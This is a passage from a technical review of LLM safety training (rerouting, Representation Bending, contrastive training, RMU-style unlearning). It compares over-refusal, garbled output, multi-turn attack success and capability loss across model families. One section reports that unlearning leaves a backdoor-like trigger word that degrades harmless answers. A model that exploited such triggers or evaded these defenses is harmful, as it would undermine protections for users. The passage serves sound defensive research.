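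Suppose, as a simplification, that all harmful states point in one direction and training deletes that direction from every hidden state. If a borderline request's state has a cosine of 0.8 with the harmful direction, the deletion shortens it to 60% of its length and turns it by 53 degrees. An unrelated request's state, with a cosine of 0.1, turns by only 6 degrees. Training would therefore leave ordinary conversation intact but might damage answers to borderline questions.

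X-Boundary adds a third loss to rerouting. Lu and colleagues expect most harmful states to end up where the model represents refusals, because the retain set includes refusals. The new loss therefore pushes the refusal states to be at right angles to the original states of harmless borderline requests.

The first table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused, averaged over four tests.

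| Model | Original | Rerouting | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9% | 35% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 31% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 46% | 20% |

The second gives the average success rate of three attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation.

| Model | Original | Rerouting | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 11% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 13% | 15% |

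In the same models, rerouting lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming by at most 1.3 points but raised over-refusal by 23 to 34 points. X-Boundary removed most of the extra refusals while reducing protection only slightly, which supports Lu and colleagues' explanation. But X-Boundary's retain set also contains borderline requests, so some of the improvement may come from those examples rather than the new loss function.

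Mistral had the largest rise in refusals here, while Llama-3 had the largest in Zou and colleagues' test. The two studies used different training data and different kinds of harmless requests, so neither ranking is a fixed property of the families. The results also give little support to the inference about norms. Qwen's activations tend to have larger norms than Llama's, so rerouting should have been weaker in Qwen, but it reduced attack success to a similar level in both. The effect of norms may be small, or the researchers' settings may have offset it.

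### Which harmless examples the training covers

The retain set can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own rerouted models and compared them with the ones Zou and colleagues had published. They measured how often each model answered harmless requests written like attacks, and how often it complied with harmful requests in eight kinds of test.

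| Version | Llama-3: harmless answered | Llama-3: attack success | Mistral: harmless answered | Mistral: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% | 34.0% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Published RR | 52.4% | 8.0% | 82.0% | 11.7% |
| Retrained RR | 89.2% | 8.6% | 97.6% | 19.2% |
| Representation Bending | 89.2% | 3.1% | 93.6% | 3.2% |

On Llama-3, the retrained version answered a share of harmless requests 37 percentage points higher than the published version did, with almost the same protection. On Mistral, it also answered more harmless requests but provided less protection.

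The published Llama-3 model showed no such problem on XSTest, where it answered 86% of the requests, against 85% for the original. Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in the retain set, so the model had trained on those requests and learned to answer that kind of borderline request but not another. Yousefpour and colleagues' training data included material closer to their own test, which may explain why their version did better. They also changed the number of steps and other settings, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

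### Refusals or gibberish?

The retain set may also affect whether a model refuses or produces gibberish when a harmless request triggers rerouting. If the retain set contains refusals, training preserves hidden states that produce polite refusals, and rerouted states can end up among them. Without refusals in the retain set, rerouted states are more likely to produce gibberish. This is a conjecture, which researchers could test by training the same model with and without refusals in the retain set and counting how often each version refuses harmless requests or responds with gibberish.

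Counting refusals without also counting garbled answers can be badly misleading. Wertheizer and colleagues tested their models on 1,320 harmless requests from the hardest part of OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. Rerouting reduced Llama-3's refusals from 66% to 17%, but the rerouted model gave garbled answers to 77% of the requests. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points. The damage was concentrated on requests that resemble harmful ones, as Lu and colleagues' explanation predicts.

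Wertheizer and colleagues used the same data and settings for Mistral and Llama-3, so their comparison of the two models is better than Zou and colleagues' original one. In their main results, the garbling rate was 22% for Mistral and 77% for Llama-3. However, a table of examples in the same paper lists Mistral's rate as 83%. If the higher figure is correct, Mistral's output was garbled slightly more often than Llama-3's, so we can't tell from this comparison which model tolerates rerouting better.

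### Representation Bending and contrastive training

Yousefpour and colleagues' method, Representation Bending, also moves harmful states but measures the movement by distance instead of angle. Its loss has four parts. The first keeps harmless states near their original positions, and the second pushes harmful states away from theirs. The third pushes the new states for harmful requests to be similar to each other, which encourages a consistent refusal. The fourth keeps the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

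This loss rewards distance without limit, whereas the rerouting loss stops falling once a harmful state is at a right angle to its original. Moving a harmful state from 100 to 200 units away lowers the loss by 50. If that also moves a harmless state by 60 units, the penalty is only 30, so the first two parts of the loss still fall by 20 in total. The researchers therefore need to stop training at the right time. They ran 300 steps on Mistral and 450 on Llama-3, and they acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to the loss weights and may produce gibberish.

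*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) limits this movement by using losses that compare distances. A harmful state should be at least 1,500 units closer to the average of the new harmful states than to its own original position. A harmless state should be at least 500 units closer to its original position than to the harmful average. Once a state meets its requirement, it no longer adds to these losses.

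Activation norms also matter when the margin is fixed. If we consider only the Euclidean distance for one token, ignoring the angle that the actual measure also includes, a harmful state with an original length of 30 would have to grow to at least 1,470, or 49 times its length, to satisfy the margin. A state of length 300 would have to grow to at least 1,200, or four times its length. The same margin could therefore require a much larger relative change in one model than in another. This is also an inference from the formula.

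Simko and colleagues tuned their contrastive training method on Llama-3 and reused the settings on Mistral. In the test with the strongest attacks, the method cut the attack success rate from 90% to 12% on Llama-3, but only from 93% to 34% on Mistral. Rerouting left the rate at 29% on Llama-3 and 41% on Mistral. According to a second automatic judge, contrastive training did worse than rerouting on Mistral, with attacks succeeding 98% of the time against 85%. The researchers suggest that the method may need adapting to each architecture. But the two models also differ in training, and the settings were chosen for Llama-3, so architecture may not be the reason.

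Wertheizer and colleagues retrained all three methods on the same data. The table shows figures from their main results for MT-Bench scores and responses to harmless requests from OR-Bench.

| Model and method | Garbled answers | Change in refusals (points) | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, rerouting | 77.1% | −48.6 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3, Representation Bending | 0.1% | +9.2 | −0.19 |
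| Llama-3, contrastive training | 28.4% | −1.1 | −0.06 |
| Mistral, rerouting | 22.1% | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Mistral, Representation Bending | 10.0% | +9.9 | −0.07 |
| Mistral, contrastive training | 33.6% | +17.6 | −2.36 |

Representation Bending damaged fluency the least in both models, though it made both more cautious. Contrastive training severely damaged Mistral, whose MMLU score fell to 25.5%, about the level of random guessing. Wertheizer and colleagues first tried the default settings in the method's code, but those settings garbled every answer. The figures in the table come from the settings in Simko and colleagues' paper, which reported that Mistral kept its general abilities with them, so the difference in training data is a likely cause of the collapse.

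Results for Representation Bending also conflict. When Simko and colleagues tested the published Llama-3 version, it scored 49% on grade-school mathematics, against 75% for the original model. Its TruthfulQA score for written answers fell from 46% to 2%, while one of its multiple-choice scores rose from 36% to 41%. Yousefpour and colleagues had found an average loss of only 1.2 points across eight ability tests, including the same mathematics benchmark. A 26-point loss on that benchmark alone would lower the average by 3.3 points. The testing procedure may therefore account for part of the apparent damage.

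### Settings that suit only one model

AnchorRep, Wertheizer and colleagues' own method, shows how much tuning can matter. It trains a model's hidden states on harmful prompts to stop resembling those of a second, frozen model, while other losses preserve the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. After this training, five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave no garbled answers to the harmless requests, and their refusal rates changed by less than 8 points.

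These uniform results required different settings across models. The weight on pushing the two models' states apart ranged from 0.5 for Vicuna, an older chat model built on Llama, to 2.0 for Llama-3 and Microsoft's Phi-3. For Mistral, the researchers chose 0.7, which raised refusals by 4 points. With the other settings unchanged, a weight of 0.18 raised refusals by 76 points, and 1.4 raised them by 49.

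The choice of layer mattered just as much in some models. On Phi-3, targeting the layer just before the middle one raised the rate of garbled answers from 0% to 48%. On Qwen-1.5-14B, the rate stayed at or below 0.2% for every layer tested. So models differ in how much error they tolerate in the operating point, although the other settings may have favoured the middle layer. The experiment doesn't show why Phi-3 is so sensitive.

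### Gemma, Qwen and larger models

Yousefpour and colleagues also applied Representation Bending to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-14B. They kept the target layers and loss weights fixed and tuned only the learning rate and number of steps. Both models stayed within a point of their original MMLU scores. But Gemma answered only 83% of the harmless requests worded like attacks, down from 99%, while Qwen still answered nearly all of them.

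Rerouting may have been stronger in Gemma than in Qwen. On one test of harmful requests, Gemma's compliance fell from 29% to 1%, while Qwen's fell from 33% to 7%. The two models also differ sevenfold in size, and the same layer number is at a different relative depth in each. Gemma's unusual normalization is another possible cause, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

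The evidence on rerouting itself covers a narrower range of models. The main comparisons in these five papers cover Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Zou and colleagues also rerouted a vision-language model built on Mistral-7B. The comparisons include no rerouted Gemma models and no rerouted models with more than about 8 billion parameters.

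## Why is unlearning by misdirected activations so sensitive to the model?

The unlearning method RMU relies on a random target vector, which Zou and colleagues decided against using for rerouting, partly because its length needed so much tuning. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied a version of RMU at layer 11 of two similar-sized models, with identical settings. Llama-3-8B kept most of its hazardous biology knowledge and lost almost nothing else. Mistral-7B lost the hazardous knowledge, but its MMLU score also fell from 59% to 35%.

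### One training step

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method and WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, computer security and chemistry. For biology, the forget set is research papers and the retain set is general Wikipedia text.

As in rerouting, researchers keep one frozen copy of the model and train a second. They choose a layer, a coefficient c and a random vector u of length 1, and keep all three fixed throughout. If h is the hidden state at that layer in the frozen copy and h′ the state in the trained one, the two losses are:

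- **Forget loss**, on the forget set: ‖h′ − cu‖²
- **Retain loss**, on the retain set: ‖h′ − h‖²

The total is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.

In each training step at layer 7, the trained copy processes a few forget texts as far as that layer, and the forget loss measures how far each hidden state is from cu. Both copies then process a few retain texts, and the retain loss measures how far their hidden states have drifted apart. The training algorithm adjusts only the weights in layers 5, 6 and 7 to lower the total loss. Dang and colleagues repeat this step 500 times with α at 1,200.

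After successful training, any text about virology produces roughly the same vector at layer 7, so the later layers receive little information about what the text says. Dang and colleagues recorded the highest logit at each generated token on 3,260 hazardous questions. RMU shifted these logits lower, which means the model had become less confident in its output. This fits its wrong or nonsensical answers.

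### Why c has to exceed the activation norm

Dang and colleagues kept c at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, at each layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activation norm on forget texts started below 6.5 and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, the norm started above 6.5 and stayed where it was, and the forget loss never converged.

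The formula allows a long vector to shrink to length 6.5, so it doesn't explain the failure. Suppose the trained layers learn the simplest response to a forget text, which is to add the same vector cu to every token's state. If the original state h is at right angles to u, the forget loss falls from ‖h‖² + c² to ‖h‖².

With a norm of 3, the loss falls 82%, from 51 to 9, and the state turns by 65 degrees. With a norm of 20, the loss falls only about 10%, from 442 to 400, and the state turns by 18 degrees. To reduce the loss further, the trained layers would have to cancel h. But h differs for every token, and most of it comes from earlier layers that the training doesn't change. Raising c to 43 would turn the state with norm 20 by 65 degrees too.

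This means the effect of c depends on its size relative to the model's activations, just as with a steering coefficient. In Shi's steering experiments, Qwen's activations were about 30 times as long as Llama's, so Qwen would also need a c about 30 times as large. The retain loss widens the gap because, as in rerouting, it penalizes the same relative shift more when the activations are longer.

The value of c matters because the hidden state always retains some of the original text, and a larger c makes that remainder relatively smaller. If training reached the target exactly, c would hardly matter to the next block, because normalization makes 6.5u and 650u identical. Dang and colleagues found that the hidden states on forget texts aligned more closely with u as c increased. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell faster and further, but MMLU accuracy fell as well.

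They also derive the link between c and this alignment mathematically, but the derivation is less convincing than the measurements because they solve for the best c for given hidden states, whereas RMU fixes c and changes the hidden states.

The random vector u may introduce another difference between architectures. Each of its entries starts as a random number between 0 and 1, so all are positive. Two such vectors have a cosine of about 0.75, whereas two directions chosen uniformly at random would be almost at right angles. The mean subtraction in LayerNorm removes the part these vectors share and leaves about half of u's length. So c might have to be twice as large in a model with LayerNorm, such as GPT-J, to have the same effect as in Llama or Mistral, which use RMSNorm. This prediction is based on the formulas rather than an experiment.

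### What Adaptive RMU fixes

Dang and colleagues' proposed remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with β‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the norm of the forget text's state in the frozen model. With β at 5, a state of length 3 gets a target of length 15, and a state of length 20 gets a target of length 100. Both losses now grow with the square of the norm, so longer activations don't upset the balance between them.

On Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions much further than ordinary RMU did. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, the improvement was 15.6% for biology and 9.6% for computer security. Researchers still have to choose the layer, α, the learning rate, the number of steps, the retain set and β, which Dang and colleagues picked from four values.

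Their tests on three other models show how much the choice of layer still matters. All three models have 32 layers, and Yi-6B comes from the Chinese company 01.AI. The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology questions and then on MMLU, with β at 5 throughout. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 64.8% / 60.0% | 71.2% / 62.0% | 67.3% / 58.7% |
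| 3 | 65.0% / 60.1% | 46.4% / 60.7% | 28.0% / 54.5% |
| 7 | 26.1% / 56.5% | 29.3% / 60.0% | 26.3% / 55.7% |
| 8 | 63.3% / 59.9% | 33.7% / 60.1% | 24.5% / 47.3% |
| 11 | 27.4% / 48.1% | 64.9% / 61.3% | 27.6% / 35.1% |
| 17 | 30.3% / 45.4% | 35.5% / 61.3% | 27.4% / 56.7% |
| 24 | 53.2% / 59.7% | 56.7% / 61.5% | 61.1% / 58.2% |

At layer 7, unlearning affected the three models similarly, removing nearly all their biology knowledge and lowering their MMLU scores by 2 to 3.5 points. The effects differed widely at other layers. Across all the layers tested, Llama lost at most 2.4 points, while Yi lost up to 14.6 and Mistral up to 23.6. Llama's losses were small partly because unlearning removed less of its biology knowledge, but at layers 5 to 7, where most of that knowledge was removed, it still lost at most 2.3 points.

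Activation norms can't easily explain these differences, because the target had the same relative length everywhere. Some of the jumps, such as the one at layer 8 in Yi, may be due to chance, since each layer has only one figure.

A rough calculation shows how a small difference between models could decide the outcome. Suppose a change to the weights moves the forget states a distance a towards a target at distance c, and also moves the retained states by a fraction k of that distance. The total loss is then

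(c − a)² + αk²a²

which is lowest at a = c/(1 + αk²). With α at 1,200, a leak of 1% lets the forget states cover 89% of the distance, but a leak of 10% stops them after 8%. The size of the leak depends on how differently a model represents the two kinds of text at that layer, so it could easily vary between families. Researchers could measure it by training with the forget loss alone and recording how far the retained states move.

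The choice of retain set should affect the leak too. Dang and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia text with harmless biology papers and harmless material on computing. None of the 29 layers they tried on Zephyr-7B then made the model forget much hazardous biology without severely damaging its general knowledge. At 26 of the layers, accuracy on hazardous biology stayed within two points of the original. It fell to 28% at layer 6, 50% at layer 8 and 30% at layer 10, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58% to 30%, 38% and 29% respectively.

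*The WMDP Benchmark* also reports better results with Wikipedia as the retain set than with texts close to the forget set. Xie and colleagues found the reverse for gradient difference in a mixture-of-experts model, where closer texts protected the experts used for the forget set. How well a retain set works may therefore depend on the method and architecture.

### How far the chosen settings differ

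An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* used a forerunner of RMU called CUT. Its target was the original hidden state plus c times a direction computed from two prompts, one telling the model it was a novice in a subject and the other that it was an expert. The researchers tuned CUT separately for Zephyr-7B and the much larger Yi-34B, keeping c at 50 for both but setting the retain weight α to 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi.

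Longer activations could explain a gap like this. The retain loss is a squared distance, so if activations were 27 times as long, the same relative shift would produce a loss about 700 times as large. But the two models also differ in size, width and training, and the paper doesn't report their activation norms.

The damage also differed between the models, mostly in subjects close to the forget set. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by 1.5 points in Zephyr and 3.9 in Yi. On computer security, Zephyr fell from 63% to 50% and Yi from 84% to 46%. Yi's higher starting score left room for a larger drop, but Yi also ended below Zephyr. On virology, both models fell to roughly chance.

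Kolbeinsson and colleagues found the same sensitivity with RMU on Llama-3-8B. They varied the layer, the retain weight (from 1 to 10,000) and the length of training (from 100 to 300 batches). Most combinations either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its general ability. The best combination, layer 3 with a retain weight of 1,000 and 250 batches, lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58% to 29% and on MMLU from 62% to 57%.

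They left c at its default, which may explain why an early layer worked best. Activation norms usually grow with depth, so a fixed c is most likely to exceed the norm in early layers. The researchers found no effective settings for Yi-1.5-9B. Some may still exist, since Adaptive RMU worked on the related Yi-6B, and a search that also varied c might have found them.

Post-training seems to matter less for RMU than for steering. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied RMU to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, then removed a quarter of each model's weights to compress it. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was 28.5% for the base version and 26.8% for the tuned one, and accuracy on MMLU was 55.6% and 55.7%. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it holds architecture and pre-training fixed.

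The settings can also depend on the data. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) tried to make Llama-3-8B and GPT-J-6B forget particular strings of text instead of a topic. The strings were email addresses, which the models had memorized in pre-training, and fake social security numbers, which the researchers had trained them to memorize. They compared their own method with RMU, among others, and tuned RMU for each model and dataset, always at layer 7.

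In the table, a forgetting score of 0 means the model still ranks the two targeted tokens first, and 100 means at least one of them has dropped out of the top 100. The last column gives the share of other memorized strings that the model could still reproduce.

| Model and data | c | α | Forgetting score | Other strings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, social security numbers | 1 | 1 | 13 | 39% |
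| Llama-3-8B, email addresses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 33% |
| GPT-J-6B, social security numbers | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 22% |
| GPT-J-6B, email addresses | 0.16 | 329 | 16 | 45% |

The chosen c for GPT-J is about 6,000 times as large for one dataset as for the other. The activation norm is unlikely to explain this, because the model and layer are the same apart from the extra training on the invented numbers. A likelier reason is that RMU worked badly everywhere. It barely hid the targeted strings and destroyed more than half of the others, so the search may have been choosing between poor options that scored about the same. These values are therefore weak evidence of how large c should be for each model.

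These results show that RMU can fail at a task unlike the one it was designed for. Ashuach and colleagues had to adapt it to target single tokens, and the strings to forget closely resembled the strings to keep, so unlearning would spread heavily from one set to the other. Llama's MMLU score changed by at most 0.2 points on these two datasets, so it did not reflect the lost strings.

### How one word can spoil a harmless question

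The forget loss applies to every token in a forget text, including ordinary technical terms that often appear there. Training can lower the loss by making the model respond to those terms whether or not the surrounding text is dangerous. If one of them appears in a harmless question, the trained layers may produce an activation close to cu at that position, and attention heads in later layers can carry it to the rest of the text.

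Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Zephyr-7B in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They replaced one of the wrong answers in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The right answer was still there, and in most subjects an out-of-place wrong answer should make a question easier.

The table shows how much accuracy the unlearned models lost on these questions compared with the original model. RSV is a variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original state instead of replacing it. The last row averages six methods that train on the model's outputs, including versions of NPO and SimNPO. The last column gives the share of the loss that a remedy described below recovered.

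| Method | Accuracy lost | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 19.0% | 34.2% |
| Adaptive RMU | 30.2% | 81.7% |
| RSV | 20.8% | 83.2% |
| Output-based methods | 43.3% | 51.7% |

The weakness therefore also affects the output-based methods, and more severely than it affects RMU. Dang and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, though nobody planted this one on purpose. They argue that these methods hide knowledge behind a trigger instead of erasing it. The results on the altered questions support the idea that a trigger hides knowledge, but they can't show whether the hazardous knowledge was erased, because those questions test only harmless knowledge.

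At layer 7, accuracy on the altered questions fell as c or β increased. But later layers and activations with larger norms require a larger c for RMU to work, so Dang and colleagues recommend an early layer.

The researchers' remedy, random noise augmentation, changes only the retain loss. For the representation-based methods, they add a small random vector to the frozen model's hidden state before using it as the target for the trained model. This adds almost no computation. Scores on the hazardous questions and on ordinary MMLU stayed about the same. On eight other benchmarks, the noise changed RMU's scores by at most 0.8 points and Adaptive RMU's by at most 1.4. With too much noise, though, accuracy on the altered questions began to fall again.

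With the noise, Adaptive RMU lost about 5.5% of its accuracy on the altered questions, while RMU still lost 12.5%. Adding the noise reverses the ranking of the two methods.

It is less clear why the noise helps. Averaged over many random draws, the squared distance to a noisy target equals the squared distance to the clean target plus a constant. The noise therefore doesn't change which hidden states minimize the retain loss, so it probably helps by affecting the course of training. For example, it might make the training algorithm take smaller effective steps. Researchers could check this by lowering the learning rate without adding noise.

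Dang and colleagues offer a proof, but it assumes that the finished model's hidden states contain the noise, which they add only during training. Even under that assumption, the proof gives a probability of at most one half that the model resists the trigger word. The measured gains don't depend on the proof.

The tokenizer could make trigger words more harmful in some families than in others. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and GPT-J about 50,000. A smaller vocabulary tends to split technical terms into more, shorter pieces, many of which also occur in harmless words. A model that learned to respond to those pieces would fail on a wider range of questions. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by asking harmless questions that contain the pieces but not the full term.

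### Misdirecting only some features

RMU pushes every entry of the hidden state in a random way, including entries that harmless text relies on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, try to concentrate the push on entries linked to the unwanted topic. Their method, SRMU, averages each entry over the forget set (f) and the retain set (r), then computes an importance score in one of three ways:

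- **Ratio:** log(1 + f/r)
- **Difference:** max(0, f − λr), where λ is a constant
- **Product:** f × r, divided by the product of the averages of f and r over all entries

With λ at 1, an entry with f = 4 and r = 1 has a ratio score of 1.6 and a difference score of 3, while an entry with f = 4 and r = 4 has scores of 0.7 and 0. Both formulas therefore favour the entry that is more specific to the forget set. The product formula instead gives the shared entry four times the score of the other. Chen and colleagues say that shared entries need cautious handling, but their loss pushes harder on entries with higher scores.

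SRMU divides all the scores by the largest one, so the maximum is 1, and gives each entry a random sign. The target for each entry is c times its sign times its score. An entry with a score of 0 gets a target of 0, not its original value, so on forget texts the loss erases the unimportant entries as well. The method is therefore less selective than its name suggests, and only the retain loss protects harmless text.

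SRMU also changes how the coefficient c sets the target's length. The length is simply c in RMU, but in SRMU it is c times the square root of the sum of the squared scores. If a model has 4,096 entries and each scores 0.3, the target's length is about 19c. Doubling the number of entries at the same scores would make the target 41% longer, so a value of c tuned on one model may be wrong for a wider one, even if their activation norms are the same.

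On Zephyr-7B, with Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU was only slightly better than RMU. It scored 57.1% on MMLU, against 56.9% for RMU and 55.0% for Adaptive RMU. Average accuracy on the hazardous biology and computer security questions, where lower is better, was 27.2% for SRMU, 28.4% for RMU and 26.0% for Adaptive RMU. Adaptive RMU thus had the lowest accuracy on both the hazardous questions and MMLU.

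Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that SRMU still works when the retain and forget sets overlap by 20–30%, where earlier methods fail. Adaptive RMU had either done almost nothing or badly damaged the model when the two sets were close. Handling this overlap would be an advance for anyone who wants to remove dangerous virology and keep the rest of biology. But Chen and colleagues tested only Zephyr-7B, so it is unknown whether choosing features makes unlearning less sensitive to the model. Running SRMU on Yi-6B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B at the layers in the table above would test this directly.

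## What do unlearning benchmarks show about side effects?

Researchers have to test several models the same way to learn how the side effects of unlearning differ between model families. Most use the TOFU, MUSE, RWKU or WMDP benchmark. Each covers both what a model should forget and what it should keep.

### What each benchmark can miss

**TOFU** contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, according to *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software suite that runs TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Because the authors are invented, models have no information about them before fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget some of them, for example a tenth.

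TOFU's "model utility" score measures how much a model retains after unlearning. It combines the probability the model gives the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. TOFU computes these three measures on questions about the invented authors not targeted for unlearning, real authors and world facts, then takes the harmonic mean of the nine results. Low values pull a harmonic mean down sharply. If eight scores are 0.6 and the ninth falls from 0.6 to 0.1, utility drops from 0.60 to 0.39, while an ordinary average would drop only to 0.54. But all nine scores come from short factual questions, so a model could lose its programming skill without any drop in its utility score.

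**MUSE** uses news articles and books, which researchers also add to the model by fine-tuning. Its first three criteria are that the model should no longer reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three are that the model should keep its knowledge of other texts, and that the method should still work with larger forget sets and with successive removal requests. MUSE measures retained knowledge by the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers to questions about the other texts, so it misses harm to abilities those texts don't involve.

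**RWKU** tests unlearning of facts about real famous people whom unmodified models already know about. It includes questions on neighbouring facts, which *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes as closely related to the person but outside what the model should forget. For a novelist, an example might be who directed the film of one of their books. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists MMLU, TruthfulQA and the trivia test TriviaQA among RWKU's checks of general ability. RWKU also scores fluency by how varied the model's wording is, which detects repetition but not nonsense that uses varied words.

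Scores on neighbouring facts are hard to compare across families because models start from different levels. In *RWKU* (2024), Llama-3-8B scores 90.7 on these facts before any unlearning, Mistral-7B 68.4 and Phi-3 Mini 58.3. A ten-point fall would be 11% of Llama-3's score but 17% of Phi-3's. The same models' fluency scores are closer together, all between 699 and 706.

WMDP checks for side effects using MMLU for knowledge and MT-Bench for conversation. Virology, college biology and computer security, the three MMLU subjects closest to WMDP's hazardous topics, together have 410 questions, under 3% of MMLU's total. If accuracy on all three fell by 50 points, the overall MMLU score would fall by only about 1.5 points.

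None of the four benchmarks routinely checks whether unlearning makes a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

### Pushing on outputs instead of hidden states

RMU and its variants act on hidden states, while gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO (negative preference optimization) act on the probabilities a model assigns to text.

Let π be the probability that the model being trained gives to a forget text, and π₀ the probability the original model gave it. Gradient ascent lowers log π. This has no minimum, so training keeps pushing just as hard long after the model has stopped producing the text. NPO instead minimizes

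−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π/π₀))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Differentiating this shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with its strength multiplied by 2π^β/(π^β + π₀^β). That factor is 1 at the start. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.18 once the text is ten billion times less likely than before, so NPO slows down as it succeeds.

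In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) work out how such a push reaches the retained examples. They compare a model after gradient difference with one trained without the forget set. For a linear model and a single example to forget, the gap between their outputs on a retained example is

s × k × e / (1 − s × d)

Here s is the strength of the push, k is the overlap between the two examples, d is the distinctiveness of the forgotten example, and e is the second model's error on the forgotten example. If d is 1, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the gap nine times as large. A modest change in settings can therefore turn mild damage into collapse, and the point where this happens depends on the data and the model. The formula is only approximate for real language models and doesn't cover RMU.

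### The same settings on four models

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) make the broadest comparison of families in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, running twelve methods on four models with one group of settings per method. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions and then on MMLU. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Zephyr-7B | Qwen3-32B |
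|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% / 66.3% | 62.3% / 55.3% | 64.5% / 60.2% | 81.5% / 80.8% |
| RMU | 32.9% / 64.3% | 37.2% / 54.7% | 27.4% / 51.1% | 83.0% / 81.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% / 60.4% | 26.3% / 48.8% | 63.9% / 60.2% | 74.5% / 82.0% |
| NPO | 52.9% / 63.1% | 39.5% / 51.2% | 45.7% / 57.5% | 83.0% / 82.1% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% / 60.9% | 39.9% / 51.9% | 47.2% / 58.4% | 83.0% / 82.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% / 26.9% | 27.4% / 39.3% | 24.7% / 26.4% | 82.8% / 81.7% |
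| Gradient difference | 24.7% / 24.2% | 26.9% / 39.3% | 24.7% / 25.7% | 83.0% / 82.0% |

Which model is damaged most depends on the unlearning method. RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 9.1 points, but lowered the two Llamas' scores by only 2.0 and 0.6. NPO and SimNPO lowered Zephyr's score the least of the three, by 2.7 and 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 to 5.4 for the Llamas.

The shared settings suit some models better than others. For RMU, Ataee and Triantafillou used a target length of 6.5 and a retain weight of 1,200, the values Dang and colleagues used on Zephyr. A target that short should have little effect on a model with long activations, which may be why RMU had no effect on Qwen. Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the activations, was the only method in the table that lowered Qwen's score on hazardous biology. But NPO and gradient ascent, which have no target length, didn't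 lower it either. Qwen was also by far the largest model and the only one in 4-bit form, so its size, its precision or too little training could also be responsible.

Qwen's stable MMLU score is weak evidence of robustness, because most of the methods removed nothing. MMLU also failed to detect some damage. Qwen's perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text rose about tenfold after gradient ascent and 29-fold after gradient difference, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 82%.

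### Do hidden-state methods do less damage?

On the two Llama models, RMU removed more hazardous knowledge than NPO and preserved more of the MMLU score. On Zephyr, it removed more but also lowered the MMLU score more. Both methods did far less harm than gradient ascent and gradient difference, except on Qwen. Part of that gap comes from the weight on the retain loss, which was 50 in NPO and only 1 in the two gradient methods.

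The difference in fluency is larger. The table shows how many times higher Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was after unlearning.

| Text | RMU | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous topics | 10⁴ | 10³¹ | 10⁷² |
| Harmless text in the same fields | 10² | 10³⁰ | 10⁷⁰ |
| Encyclopedia | 1.0 | 1.1 | 10³ |

After unlearning with NPO, the model could no longer predict harmless text on biology or computing, though it still answered most multiple-choice questions on those subjects. Singh and colleagues similarly found that SimNPO made Llama-3.2-3B repeat itself, while RMU caused little repetition.

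TOFU gives the opposite ranking. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials and scaled utility so that the original model scores 1. SimNPO scored 1.00, NPO 0.99 and gradient difference 0.79, while RMU came last with 0.61. However, their utility score combines TOFU's own measure with fluency on the forget set, where models treated with RMU often produce nonsense. RMU's low score may therefore partly reflect how it forgets rather than harm to anything else.

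Tuning matters for NPO too. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that NPO's retain score on TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.69 when the forget set was 1% of the authors to 0.60 at 5% and 0.22 at 10%.

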